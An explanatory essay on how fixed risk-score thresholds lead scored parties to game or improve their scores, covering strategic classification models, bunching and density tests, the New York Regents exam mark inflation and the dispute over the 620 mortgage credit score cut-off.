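# How Numeric Risk Thresholds Change the Behaviour of Those Scored Against Them

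## Why does a threshold change what people do?

Many institutions handle risk by giving each case a number and treating the case differently once the number passes a fixed threshold. Lenders do this with borrowers, transplant systems with patients, engineers with industrial plants and, more recently, AI developers with their own models. A fixed threshold is quick to apply and makes favouritism harder. It also gives anyone with a score just on the wrong side a reason to change it, which they can usually do either by reducing the risk or by changing the number while the risk stays the same.

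A *risk score* is a number or ranked category meant to represent how dangerous, urgent or unreliable something is. A *threshold* is the score at which treatment changes. A *gate* is a decision, such as a release or an approval, that depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. The *scored party* is the person, team or organisation whose outcome depends on the score, whether or not they also calculate it.

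| | Lending | Medicine | Industry | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A borrower's credit score | An urgency tier on a transplant list | The estimated frequency of a serious accident | A model's result on a test of dangerous abilities |
| Threshold | 620 points | The boundary between tier 3 and tier 2 | The frequency above which a plant needs a more reliable shutdown system | The level at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards |
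| Gate | Can the lender sell the loan on? | Does this patient get an offer before that one? | Does the design win approval? | Does the developer release the model? |
| Scored party | The borrower, and the lender who wants to sell | The patient, and the hospital acting for the patient | The company that runs the plant | The developer |

Which side of the threshold is favourable varies from case to case. A borrower wants a high score, a plant owner wants a low one, and a hospital seeking a heart for its patient benefits if the patient looks sicker.

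### A slope and a step

A score can matter without any threshold. Suppose a lender cuts the price of a loan by 10 for every extra point, so that a borrower who climbs from 520 to 620 saves 1,000. If each point costs 50 to obtain, nobody buys any. Now suppose the lender instead gives the whole 1,000 discount for reaching 620. A borrower at 619 can then save 1,000 by spending 50 on one more point.

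If the financial reward rose by 5 per point, every borrower in the range would still have a reason to raise their score, but that reason would be as strong at 540 as at 619. A threshold concentrates the same money at one score, so an extra point earns nothing across most of the range.

The United States sorts adults waiting for a heart into six tiers of urgency. In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) describe cliff edges between these tiers, where a small change in therapy can greatly raise a patient's priority. The United States already uses a continuous score to allocate lungs. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a continuous score softens the cliffs but still lets clinicians alter the facts that go into it.

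### The cost of crossing

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a two-player game, a form that much later work has adopted. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. "Contestant" sees the rule and may change the case before Jury judges it, at a cost that depends on how far the case moves. Jury wants to classify the *original* cases correctly, while Contestant weighs the benefit of acceptance against the cost of the change.

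In their notation, a rejection is worth −1 to Contestant and an acceptance +1, so crossing the threshold gains Contestant 2. Contestant therefore moves from a rejected point *x* to an accepted point *y* only if the cost *c*(*x*, *y*) is strictly below 2.

With a single score and a constant price per point, the rule comes down to one division. Let crossing be worth *V* and each point cost *k*. A scored party at *s*, below a threshold *T*, moves if *k*(*T* − *s*) < *V*, which is to say if it stands fewer than *V*/*k* points short. Take a threshold of 620, a benefit of 1,000 and a cost of 50 a point. The reach is 20 points:

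| Starting score | Cost of reaching 620 | Net gain from crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 619 | 50 | 950 |
| 610 | 500 | 500 |
| 601 | 950 | 50 |
| 600 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 599 | 1,050 | −50 |

So everyone from 601 to 619 has a reason to raise their score to 620, the borrower at 600 is indifferent, and anyone below 600 has no reason to try. Those who raise their scores stop at exactly 620, because the next point costs another 50 and brings no benefit. If there were 100 borrowers at each score to begin with, there are now 2,000 at 620 and none from 601 to 619. This pile-up is called *bunching*, and researchers use statistical tests to look for it as a sign of manipulation.

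The benefit *V* and the cost of a point *k* determine how far below the threshold people have a reason to move. Doubling the benefit or halving the cost of a point extends that band down to 581. Even if the score itself hasn't changed, a threshold that nobody gamed when little depended on it can therefore attract a great deal of effort once another institution uses it for something more valuable.

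The model simplifies by assuming that scored parties know the rule and how much money or effort they would need to raise their score, and that spending it always gains them the points. Keeping the rule secret would weaken the first assumption, but Hardt and colleagues doubt it would stay secret, because outsiders can often work out a rule by watching whom it accepts.

### Gaming and real improvement

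The argument so far holds however the borrower gains the points, but the lender's main concern is how they were gained. *Real improvement* means changing the score by changing the underlying risk. *Gaming* means changing the score without a matching change in the risk. (Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" more narrowly, for methods that break no rule; here it also includes fraud.) Their paper opens with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils based on the number of books at home, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread.

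Suppose that, before anyone reacted, 10% of borrowers at 620 defaulted, and the rate rose by 0.2 percentage points for each point below that. If the 1,900 newcomers to 620 gamed their scores, they still default at their old rates, 12% on average, so the 2,000 borrowers now at 620 have an overall default rate of 11.9%. The lender also can no longer tell borrowers who used to score 601 from those who were already at 620. If the newcomers really improved, they default at 10% too, and a score of 620 indicates the same risk as before.

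When every borrower pays the same price per point, a lender can undo the first kind of damage by raising the threshold. If it moves to 639, exactly those who started at 620 or above end up across it, though everyone who started between 620 and 638 must now pay for something they used to get free. This fix fails when prices differ. If some borrowers can buy points at 25 each and others only at 200, the first group can reach 620 from as low as 581, the second only from 616. A borrower at 585 who pays the lower price then qualifies, while a sounder one at 612 who faces the higher price does not, and no single threshold puts them back in order. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies the general version of this problem, in which data become less informative the more strongly decisions depend on them.

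*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) points out an exception, which is that manipulation can make predictions better when the people who find it easy are also the people with the outcome the decision-maker is looking for. If only well-organised borrowers could manage some tedious trick with their accounts, and they repaid more often, the trick would help predict repayment. Whether the people who can game a score are the ones with the desired outcome needs evidence in each case.

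Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, argue that people can game a score instead of improving because the evaluator sees features, such as a test mark, but not the effort behind them. In their classroom example, a student can study, which raises both the test mark and the homework mark, or cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers. To use invented numbers, suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks to each piece of work, and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3 marks to one piece. If only the test counts, cheating on it adds 3 marks and studying adds 2. If both count equally, studying adds 4 marks in total and cheating adds 3. But if an hour of cheating added 5 marks, a student who split the hour between the two kinds would gain 2.5 marks on each piece, more than the 2 from studying, so no weighting of the marks could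 make study the better choice. More generally, they prove that an evaluator can induce the effort it wants only if the scored party cannot convert that effort into another kind that yields better features.

Distance from the threshold also matters, because people just below it can gain more by manipulating their score than by improving. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can manipulate, improve or do nothing. Improvement costs more than manipulation, but it tends to raise the score further and makes the person truly qualified. The effect of either action is uncertain. Suppose crossing the threshold is worth 1,000. Manipulation costs 200 and adds 0 to 20 points, while improvement costs 500 and adds 10 to 50, with all values in each range equally likely. Someone 5 points short would then gain an average of 550 by manipulating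 and 500 by improving, whereas someone 15 points short would gain 50 by manipulating and 375 by improving.

- Someone 4 points short has an 80% chance with manipulation, worth 600 after costs. Improvement is certain to succeed and worth 500. This person manipulates.
- Someone 15 points short has only a 25% chance with manipulation, worth 50. Improvement succeeds 87.5% of the time and is worth 375, so this person improves.
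- At 35 points short neither action pays.

The model yields other patterns as the effort required for improvement changes. If improvement takes enough effort, nobody chooses it. In every pattern, the people nearest the threshold manipulate, because they need only a small change in score and gain nothing from the larger change that improvement can bring. This result is derived from stated assumptions about rational actors, not from observing real borrowers. It suggests that cases clustered at a threshold are a poor place to look for improvement, even when the threshold causes a lot of improvement among people further below it.

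### Five responses

The designers of a threshold hope for real improvement, such as a borrower paying off debt for good or a plant owner replacing a vessel that could burst with one that cannot. The other four responses can all change the decision without changing the risk.

*Altering inputs* means changing the facts or figures used to calculate the score. For example, a borrower opens new credit lines so that existing debt is a smaller share of the total limit. In heart transplantation, the input is a treatment. After a 2018 rule gave high priority to patients on a balloon pump that assists the heart, the share of patients supported by one until transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%, according to figures that Anagnostides and colleagues cite. Some of those patients will have needed the pump for medical reasons, so the rise alone does not show how much gaming occurred.

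*Splitting* means dividing one system into parts that are scored separately, so that each part scores lower than the whole. If approval requires a score under 10, a system that would score 12 may be approved as two systems that score 6 each. *Relabelling* means describing a system, function or permission differently so that it falls into a lighter category or outside the rule. Neither requires a false figure, because the scored party changes what the score applies to, which the basic model treats as fixed.

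The last response is *changing or bypassing the rule*. A scored party may lobby to move the threshold, rewrite it if the rule is its own, or use an exception. Organ allocation is again an example, though here the bodies running the queue bypass the rule. The regional organisations that place donated organs in the United States may skip the priority list when an organ is at risk of going to waste. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of kidneys placed this way rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. The threshold therefore determined fewer placements than it appeared to, even if every patient's score was accurate.

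These responses can be hard to tell apart. An engineer who recalculates a risk with better data may be correcting an error or changing an input to meet the threshold, and the paperwork can look the same in both cases.

### Who does the scoring

How cheaply a scored party can move its score depends heavily on who produces it. Three arrangements recur.

An outsider may calculate the score from records it gathers itself, as a credit bureau does. A borrower who wants to change the score then has to change something that other firms will report, which takes money or time.

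In other cases, the scored party supplies the inputs to a fixed formula. Hospitals, for example, choose and report the treatments that determine a patient's priority tier for a transplant. These choices follow the rule closely. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer (2024), in *Rationing through Classification*, note that when American liver allocation stopped counting a stay in intensive care towards priority in 2002, intensive care admissions of liver transplant candidates fell by roughly half. They also point out that one hospital acts for many patients, which the basic model leaves out. If a hospital pushes a less sick patient up the list, it may push down a sicker patient of its own. The only hospital in a region bears more of that harm than one among many rivals, and they cite earlier research in which overtreatment of heart patients was more common where more transplant centres competed.

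In the remaining arrangement, the scored party picks the method, supplies the data, runs the calculation and reads the result. Companies assessing their own plants and AI developers testing their own models can both be in this position. Moving the score by a point may then take no more than a different assumption in a spreadsheet or an afternoon less of testing. In the model, *k* falls towards zero and the reach *V*/*k* has no obvious limit. Any restraint has to come from professional conscience, an auditor, legal liability or the fear of being found out. The scored party can also see a provisional answer before settling on a final one, so even an honest team may check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one.

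### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The idea that using a measure spoils it is older than any of these models. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) reviews Britain's unhappy experience with a system of monetary control adopted in 1971. It is a reprint of a paper that Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, first presented at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies the paper as the first appearance of what became Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording: any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The regularity Goodhart had in mind linked the amount of money people held to incomes and interest rates.

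The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the version of Goodhart's law that most people know: when a measure becomes a target, "it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of open science, traces it to her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s while studying how governments evaluate social programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably got there first. Under Campbell's law, the more weight a social statistic carries in decisions, the harder people will press to falsify it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. The second effect goes beyond Goodhart's law. A pump fitted to raise a patient's priority muddles the waiting list, and it also exposes the patient to the pump's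 complications.

Neither law depends on a threshold. In one of Campbell's own examples, teaching contractors in Texarkana whose pay rose with their pupils' test scores taught the answers to particular test questions. Goodhart's law implies that a measure will degrade, but not for whom or by how much. With a threshold, we can predict who has a reason to change their score and where they will stop, provided we know how much crossing it changes the outcome and how hard it is to raise the score by each point. Borrowers at 560 and 700 had no reason to change their scores, so those scores are as informative as before. The distortion is concentrated around 620, the lender's cutoff. It stays there only if raising a score is hard, and it may be very easy when the scored parties mark their own work.

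## How can an outsider tell that a threshold is being gamed?

Outsiders rarely see anyone change a score, but they can often obtain the final scores. If people just short of a threshold have been moving across it, there should be too few cases just on one side and too many just on the other. Economists developed ways to measure this using tax records, where incomes tend to cluster just below the level at which a higher rate begins.

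### Measuring the pile-up

*Bunching estimation* starts with a chart of how many cases have each score. The analyst marks off the range of scores that the threshold could plausibly have affected, then fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts outside that range, so that the pile-up doesn't distort the curve. Extending the curve across the gap gives an estimate of how many cases would have had each score without the threshold.

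Let *n* be the actual number of cases at a score and *e* the number the curve predicts. If the high side is the favourable one, then

- excess = Σ(*n* − *e*), added up over the disturbed scores at or above the threshold
- gap = Σ(*e* − *n*), added up over the disturbed scores below it

Here is an invented example for the lender's threshold of 620:

| Score | Predicted (*e*) | Actual (*n*) | Difference |
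|---|---|---|---|
| 616 | 96 | 90 | −6 |
| 617 | 97 | 82 | −15 |
| 618 | 98 | 71 | −27 |
| 619 | 99 | 57 | −42 |
| 620 | 100 | 190 | +90 |
| 621 | 101 | 101 | 0 |

The data show 90 more borrowers at 620 than the curve predicts, and 90 fewer across the scores from 616 to 619. The curve predicted 390 borrowers at those four lower scores, so about 23% of them moved. Comparing the excess with the gap is a useful check, since the two should be equal if people only move up and nobody enters or leaves the data.

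*Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a World Bank guide for beginners, lists two assumptions behind the method: people move in only one direction and not from far away, and the distribution would be smooth without the threshold. It calls the second assumption potentially strong. Analysts usually test it by checking whether the result holds when they change the width of the excluded range and the shape of the curve.

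A pile-up at a threshold can be misleading evidence of gaming when the threshold is a round number. *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, by Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem, found that incomes in Pakistani tax records piled up at round numbers as well as at tax thresholds. Because many thresholds are round numbers, an analyst has to check how large the pile-up is at round numbers where nothing changes.

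The same paper shows why a small pile-up can understate how many people want to be on the better side of a threshold. At some thresholds in Pakistan, taxpayers who earned slightly too much owed more tax on their whole income and would have been better off earning less. Some stayed in that range anyway, presumably because they had not noticed or could not easily adjust. Kleven and Waseem use the share who stayed to correct their estimate of the response. If the range still holds 60% of the people the curve predicts, only 40% were free to respond, and the pile-up would be 2.5 times as large if everyone had been.

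### Testing for a jump

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, asks only whether the number of cases jumps at the threshold. The test, which appeared in a journal in 2008, has become the standard one. It counts cases in narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold, and fits a separate line to the bins on each side, giving most weight to the nearest. The two lines give two estimates of the distribution's height at the threshold, *f*⁺ just above and *f*⁻ just below. The quantity of interest is

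θ = ln *f*⁺ − ln *f*⁻

which is zero if there is no jump. Suppose the lines meet the threshold at 120 cases per point above and 80 below, so that θ = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the lines use cases up to 10 points away on each side, McCrary's formula gives a standard error of 0.10. The jump is four times that, far too large to be chance.

The test assumes that the distribution would be continuous without the threshold and that people change scores in one direction only. McCrary imagines teachers who mark a test that decides which pupils attend summer school. They fail some pupils who just passed but would benefit from summer school, and pass an equal number who just failed but would not benefit. The counts on either side of the pass mark stay level, so the test misses the manipulation. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) makes the same objection, using an example in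 which one teacher pushes marks up and another pushes them down. The test also works only if people can control their scores precisely. If borrowers can nudge their scores but can't predict where they will land, the whole distribution shifts and no jump appears at the threshold.

A density test can find no significant jump in the number of cases at a threshold even when people are gaming it. Researchers often treat people just either side of a threshold as a natural experiment, which works only if nobody chose their side, and they commonly report a non-significant density test as proof that nobody did. In *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, Fitzgerald (2024) reran 45 such tests with data from 36 publications. In over 44% of them, the data could not rule out a 50% jump at the threshold. Fitzgerald proposes putting the burden of proof on the researcher, who would first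 state the largest jump that would be harmless, then claim there is no meaningful gaming only if the whole confidence interval lies inside that limit.

### Three comparisons

Both methods depend on guessing what the scores would have looked like without the threshold. An analyst can do better with a real comparison.

An outsider can compare scored parties who have different reasons or opportunities to cross the threshold. The World Bank guide reproduces a chart of American taxpayers in which self-employed people bunch at a tax threshold and wage earners do not. Self-employed people report their own income, while employers report wages, which suggests that much of the bunching comes from control over the figures. The transplant research used the same method to compare regions with more and fewer competing hospitals. The weakness of this method is that the groups may differ in other ways.

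When a rule changes, an outsider can compare scores before and after. If the threshold moves from 620 to 640 and the pile-up moves with it, a natural lump in the distribution cannot explain the pile-up. If the threshold stays the same but a new rule makes gaming harder, a shrinking pile-up points to gaming. Because other things may have changed in the same year, the best comparisons also follow a group that the new rule did not affect.

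Independent re-scoring is the most direct of the three. Someone with no stake in the result, and ideally no knowledge of the original scores, scores the same cases again. If the original scores are too generous just above the threshold but not elsewhere, someone has been inflating scores to get cases over it. This method doesn't assume that ungamed scores would form a smooth curve. But it detects only gaming in the scoring itself. If a doctor fits a balloon pump to get a patient over the threshold, a second assessor will still count the pump, because the patient is in fact on one.

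### The New York Regents examinations

Pupils in New York State take the Regents examinations to graduate from high school. For most of the 2000s, teachers at a pupil's own school marked the papers. The most important pass mark was 65 out of 100, though 55 was enough for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1,629,910 core-subject examinations taken by 514,632 New York City pupils between 2004 and 2010.

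The marks had sharp spikes at 55 and 65 and gaps just below. Dee and colleagues fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to the distribution of marks and averaged the excess and the gap. They estimate that teachers inflated about 6% of all the examinations and about 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

Several details rule out innocent explanations. Pupils could not aim for exactly 65, because only the markers had the charts that converted raw points into final marks. Tests for younger pupils in the same city also had important pass marks, but the state marked those centrally and their distributions were smooth. In English, one more point on an essay usually added four to the final mark, enough to lift a 61 to 65 but not a 60. The gap below 65 was, if anything, larger at 64 than at the marks just below it. Honest correction of errors would have made the gap smaller at 64, because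 some papers would have risen there from 60.

Rechecking only unfavourable results can push scores across a threshold, even if each correction is defensible. In the exam case, the rules required a second marking of maths and science papers that scored 60 to 64, so teachers may just have been correcting mistakes. Dee and colleagues still regard this as manipulation, because it would mean correcting only the mistakes that hurt a pupil, and only until the pupil passed.

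Inflation varied little with the incentives schools faced. Schools that had missed federal performance targets inflated 44.1% of near-miss papers, and schools that had met them inflated 43.8%. In a randomised trial of bonuses linked partly to Regents results, schools offered bonuses inflated slightly less than the others (41.3% against 44.2%). Inflation was also common before the city and federal accountability systems began. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mostly wanted to spare their pupils the consequences of failing. In terms of the basic model, the benefit of crossing the threshold went to the pupil, and the teacher valued it. An investigator who had looked only at money and school ratings might therefore have wrongly cleared all the schools.

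The strongest evidence came from changes to the marking rules. In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* reported the odd distribution of marks. That May the state banned schools from re-scoring near misses. The city then tried central marking, by teachers from other schools, in a pilot group before extending it to everyone in 2013. Dee and colleagues found no sign that officials had picked the pilot schools for their results. The table gives the estimated share of near-miss papers inflated to reach 65:

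| June examinations | Rule in force | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school marks and may re-score | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school marks, no re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |

By June 2013, with central marking everywhere, the pile-up had gone. The newspaper stories, as well as the ban, may have contributed to the fall in 2011. The 2012 figures are harder to attribute to either, because both groups had read the same stories and were subject to the same ban, yet inflation disappeared only where outsiders did the marking. Whether central marking would have been enough without the ban is unknown, because no school had central marking without it.

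Dee and colleagues also used the reforms to measure how inflated marks affected pupils. They compared pupils with marks around 65 to pupils safely above, before and after the change. Having a mark inflated raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points, so about one in six pupils at the margin graduated only because of it. It also lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, although that estimate is much less precise. Pupils who failed without having their marks inflated often studied and tried again. An inflated pass replaced that improvement for some pupils, cutting the chance of scoring 75 or more within two years by 14.4 points.

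### What a pile-up leaves open

The Regents case is unusually clear because the markers could target the pass mark but the pupils could not. Elsewhere, scores may bunch just inside a threshold because of real improvement. Plant owners who must get an accident frequency below a limit may spend just enough on safer equipment to do so, and their results would bunch in the same way as if they had altered the figures. An outsider can distinguish the two only with evidence about the underlying risk, such as later accidents or defaults.

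The gatekeeper can also create a jump by deciding which cases enter the data. If lenders approve more applicants at 620 than at 619, the number of approved loans will jump at 620 even if no borrower has changed a score. This possibility matters in the dispute over that threshold. McCrary gives an example from the US House of Representatives. In House elections from 1900 to 1990, the distribution of Democratic margins has no jump at the winning line, but votes on bills inside the House have a large one, with narrow passes far outnumbering narrow defeats. Members trade votes, and the bills most likely to reach the floor are those expected to pass narrowly, so the jump arises without any miscounting.

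An outsider also cannot tell from the size of a pile-up how strongly people respond. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) prove that without some restriction on the underlying distribution, the amount of bunching carries no information about the strength of the response to tax. The same pile could have come from a narrow range of incomes with many people at each level or from a wider range with fewer at each. Some people would have moved further in the second case, but the data do not show where they started.

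Splitting and relabelling are even harder to detect, because they can leave no pile-up. Each part of a split system can pass comfortably, and a relabelled system may not appear in the records. At best, there is a gap on the unfavourable side of the threshold with no matching excess on the other, but this could equally be because people have abandoned risky projects. To detect splitting or relabelling, an investigator needs a separately sourced list of everything that should have been scored.

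### When there are only a few dozen cases

New York had more than a million examinations, but the density test is less reliable with little data. If the earlier example had 6 cases per point above the threshold and 4 below, instead of 120 and 80, the jump would still be 50%, but the standard error would rise from 0.10 to 0.45 and the result would look like chance. The range of plausible answers would run from 28% fewer cases just above the threshold to about three times as many.

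A simpler test also tends to miss gaming when few cases lie near the boundary. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026), which covers rules that combine several scores, builds on the idea that about half of the cases closest to a boundary should fall on each side. With 40 such cases, at least 27 would have to be on the favourable side for an analyst to reject chance at the usual 5% level. If a quarter of the cases just below the boundary had moved above it, the expected split would be 25 to 15, and the test would miss the gaming about 70% of the time. With 4,000 cases and the same share moved, the test would almost certainly detect it.

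A very small sample can make it look as if no one is gaming the threshold. Huang (2026) shows in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* that when few people bunch, the usual estimate tends to fall to zero despite a real response. If the sample happens to contain no bunchers, the usual confidence interval shrinks to a single point, which makes the wrong estimate look exact. Conventional tests can also perform poorly when a score takes only a few separate values, according to *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016). A grade from 1 to 4, for example, provides very few points for fitting a smooth curve.

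Independent re-scoring suits a small number of systems, because an investigator can redo every case. Suppose a second team re-scores 30 systems that narrowly passed and finds 24 of them riskier than the first team did. If the two teams were equally likely to be the harsher on each system, the second would find 24 or more riskier about once in 1,400 tries. The second team may be stricter in general, so it should also re-score systems nowhere near the threshold. If it is just as harsh on those, the threshold does not explain the difference.

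Records of how a score was calculated can help an outsider judge even a single case. Successive drafts may show a failing result, then one changed assumption, then a pass. An honest correction could produce the same sequence, so it helps to check whether the new assumption had support at the time and whether the same team ever revises results that already pass. Later operating data can show whether the assumption was right, and staff who were present may know why it changed. The outsider needs access to this evidence, but the scored party usually holds the drafts and employs the staff.

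## What happened around credit score cut-offs?

Much of the evidence on credit score thresholds comes from a dispute over the 620 cut-off in American mortgage lending. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) reported that some borrowers with scores just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below it, although a higher score is supposed to mean a lower risk. They attributed this to loans above 620 being easier to sell on. Other economists found the same reversal in cases where loans above 620 were no more likely to be sold.

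The score in question is the FICO score, named after the Fair Isaac Corporation. It ranks people by how likely they are to have trouble repaying in the next two years, from one missed payment to bankruptcy. As Keys and colleagues explain, the formula uses a person's credit history, including the types of credit they use and how much they owe, but not their income or assets. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800. Mortgages last far longer than two years, and researchers at Freddie Mac found that the score loses about a quarter of its predictive power over three to five years.

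### Where 620 came from

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In the mid-1990s both began telling lenders how to use credit scores. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011), trace the 620 cut-off to this advice. Fannie Mae had found that the very small share of borrowers scoring 620 or less accounted for about half of eventual defaults. In a 1995 letter to lenders, Freddie Mac set out three levels of scrutiny. Applicants above 660 needed only a basic review, and those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one. Below 620, lenders were to be "cautious" and examine every aspect of the applicant's credit history in particular detail.

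Neither company refused to buy loans made to borrowers who scored below 620. Lenders were supposed to examine those applications more closely, but they could still approve one if they found good reasons to, such as large savings, and then sell the loan in the usual way.

The rule then spread through software written by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which most lenders used. The programs took in an applicant's details and returned either an approval or a referral. An approval was usually final. After a referral, staff might collect more documents, ask about a recent loss of income or interview the applicant in person. The programs calculated risk on a smooth scale, but extra rules overrode the calculation for certain groups, including everyone below 620. An applicant at 619 was therefore noticeably more likely to face a manual review than an otherwise identical applicant at 620. Lenders also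 used the programs for loans they meant to keep or sell elsewhere.

### More defaults on the safer side

Keys and colleagues studied more than a million subprime home-purchase loans made between 2001 and 2006. Lenders had sold all of them to be bundled into securities, a process called *securitisation*. The investors who bought the securities were mostly clients of investment banks, not Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

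The study focuses on *low-documentation* loans, for which borrowers did not have to prove their income. The number of these loans jumped at a score of 620, by an estimated 73% to 193% depending on the year and about 110% on average. Scores in the general population show no such jump, so it must have arisen between the application and the sale. Interest rates and the size of loans relative to house prices were about the same on both sides of 620.

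Loans to borrowers with scores just above 620 were 10% to 25% more likely to default within two years than loans to those just below it. About 5% of low-documentation loans defaulted, so the difference was roughly half a percentage point to one point.

Keys and colleagues explain the reversal by distinguishing hard from soft information about borrowers. Hard information, such as a credit score, is easy to write into a contract and pass on. Soft information, such as how secure the applicant's job seems, takes effort to gather, and an investor buying thousands of loans never sees it. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to make that effort than one that expects to keep it and bear the loss if the borrower defaults. Keys and colleagues argue that investors had adopted 620 as a rule of thumb for what to buy, so lenders could sell a loan more easily at 620 than at 619 and checked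 borrowers at 620 less carefully.

Among loans with full documentation, the number of loans doubled at a score of 600 instead of 620, but default rates were about the same on either side. Keys and colleagues take this as support for their account, because a lender with proof of income and assets has less soft information to neglect.

They also considered whether borrowers had pushed their own scores over the line. They thought it unlikely, since Fair Isaac says that raising a score usually takes three to six months and is hard to do precisely.

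### Bubb and Kaufman's reply

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac addressed their advice to lenders, and those who sold loans to either company were contractually bound to follow it. Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders therefore had a reason to screen borrowers less carefully once scores reached 620, whether or not loans were easier to sell from that score. Keys and colleagues had assumed instead that investors followed the advice and lenders merely reacted to the investors.

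They support this with a model of a lender that keeps every loan. Investigating an applicant has a fixed cost *c*, expressed as a fraction of the loan. It exposes a future defaulter with probability *s*, and a defaulter repays nothing. If a fraction *x* of applicants at a given score would repay, investigating one of them saves the lender (1 − *x*)*s* on average. The lender investigates when that exceeds *c*, which means whenever

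*x* < 1 − *c*/*s*

Suppose a loan is for 100,000, and investigating an applicant costs 5,000 and catches half of those who would default. Investigating breaks even when 10% of applicants would default. If applicants are slightly riskier than that, the lender investigates all 100 of them, turns away 5 of the 10 who would default and makes 95 loans, of which 5.3% go bad. If they are slightly safer, it skips the investigations and makes 100 loans, and 10% go bad. Both the number of loans and the default rate jump at the line, as they did at 620, even though this lender never sells its loans and acts sensibly throughout.

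A jump in defaults therefore fits both accounts, but they differ over resale. If easier resale caused the laxer checks, the share of loans that lenders sold should rise at 620. Keys and colleagues could not test this with their main data, which contained only loans that had been sold. Bubb and Kaufman used records covering more than half of all outstanding American mortgages, including those that lenders kept.

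| Loans made in 2003–2007 | Score | Change in default rate (percentage points) | Change in share of loans sold (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy | 620 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
| Small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy | 660 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Too large for them to buy | 620 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Too large for them to buy | 660 | +3.2 | no significant change |

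Among the smaller loans, the default rate rose from 23.2% to 26.5% at 620, while the share that lenders sold fell very slightly. Among the larger loans, however, the share sold rose by two percentage points, from 80.7%. Bubb and Kaufman point out that lax checks could cause such a rise. Lenders who investigate applicants less know less about them, so buyers may worry less that lenders are keeping the best loans and selling the rest.

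They then looked at 2008 and the first half of 2009, when private investors had almost stopped buying mortgages. The number of loans still jumped at 620 and 660, and defaults still rose, though by less. The jumps also appeared among the third of loans that federal agencies insured or guaranteed, even though lenders sold virtually all of these, whatever the score. The jump at 620 was larger in 2009 and 2010 than at any time during the boom in private securitisation.

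### Counting sales or measuring their likelihood

Keys and colleagues had a different measure of how easy it was to sell a loan. They counted the loans sold at each score and treated a jump in that number as a sign of easier resale. The number sold is the product of two things:

loans sold = loans made × share of loans sold

If a lender makes 100 loans at a credit score of 619 and 200 at 620, and sells 90% of each group, its sales double from 90 to 180. It still has a 10% chance of being left with any given loan, so it has the same reason to check borrowers at both scores. To show how misleading the number of loans sold could be, Bubb and Kaufman applied the same method to loans that lenders had *kept*. The number of these loans rose by about 41% at 620 and their default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, which by the original reasoning would mean that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

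Changes in state law provided another test of the two sides' claims. Georgia and New Jersey passed strict laws against predatory lending in the early 2000s and soon weakened them. The laws made buyers of a loan liable for some of the lender's misconduct, and the main rating agencies refused to rate securities containing Georgia loans. In an April 2008 draft, Keys and colleagues estimated that the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank by around 95% while the strict versions were in force, then returned. They argued that a law hindering resale should have made no difference if 620 were simply the lenders' own rule for checking applicants.

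Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, for example by requiring lenders to have reason to believe that certain borrowers could repay. They found no drop in the share of loans sold in either state. The default figures also fit the resale account badly. If that account were right, there would be more defaults above 620 in normal times and no difference under the laws. In these two states, Keys and colleagues instead found no difference in normal times and fewer defaults above 620 under the laws.

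Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private investors, and so had hidden a rise in resale that occurred only in the second. Bubb and Kaufman answered in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (2011) that the markets overlapped, since at least 18% of the smaller loans passed between the two kinds of owner at some point. They also objected to studying low-documentation loans alone. Not asking for proof of income is itself a form of lax checking, and the share of low-documentation loans jumps at 620, so selecting those loans biases the comparison.

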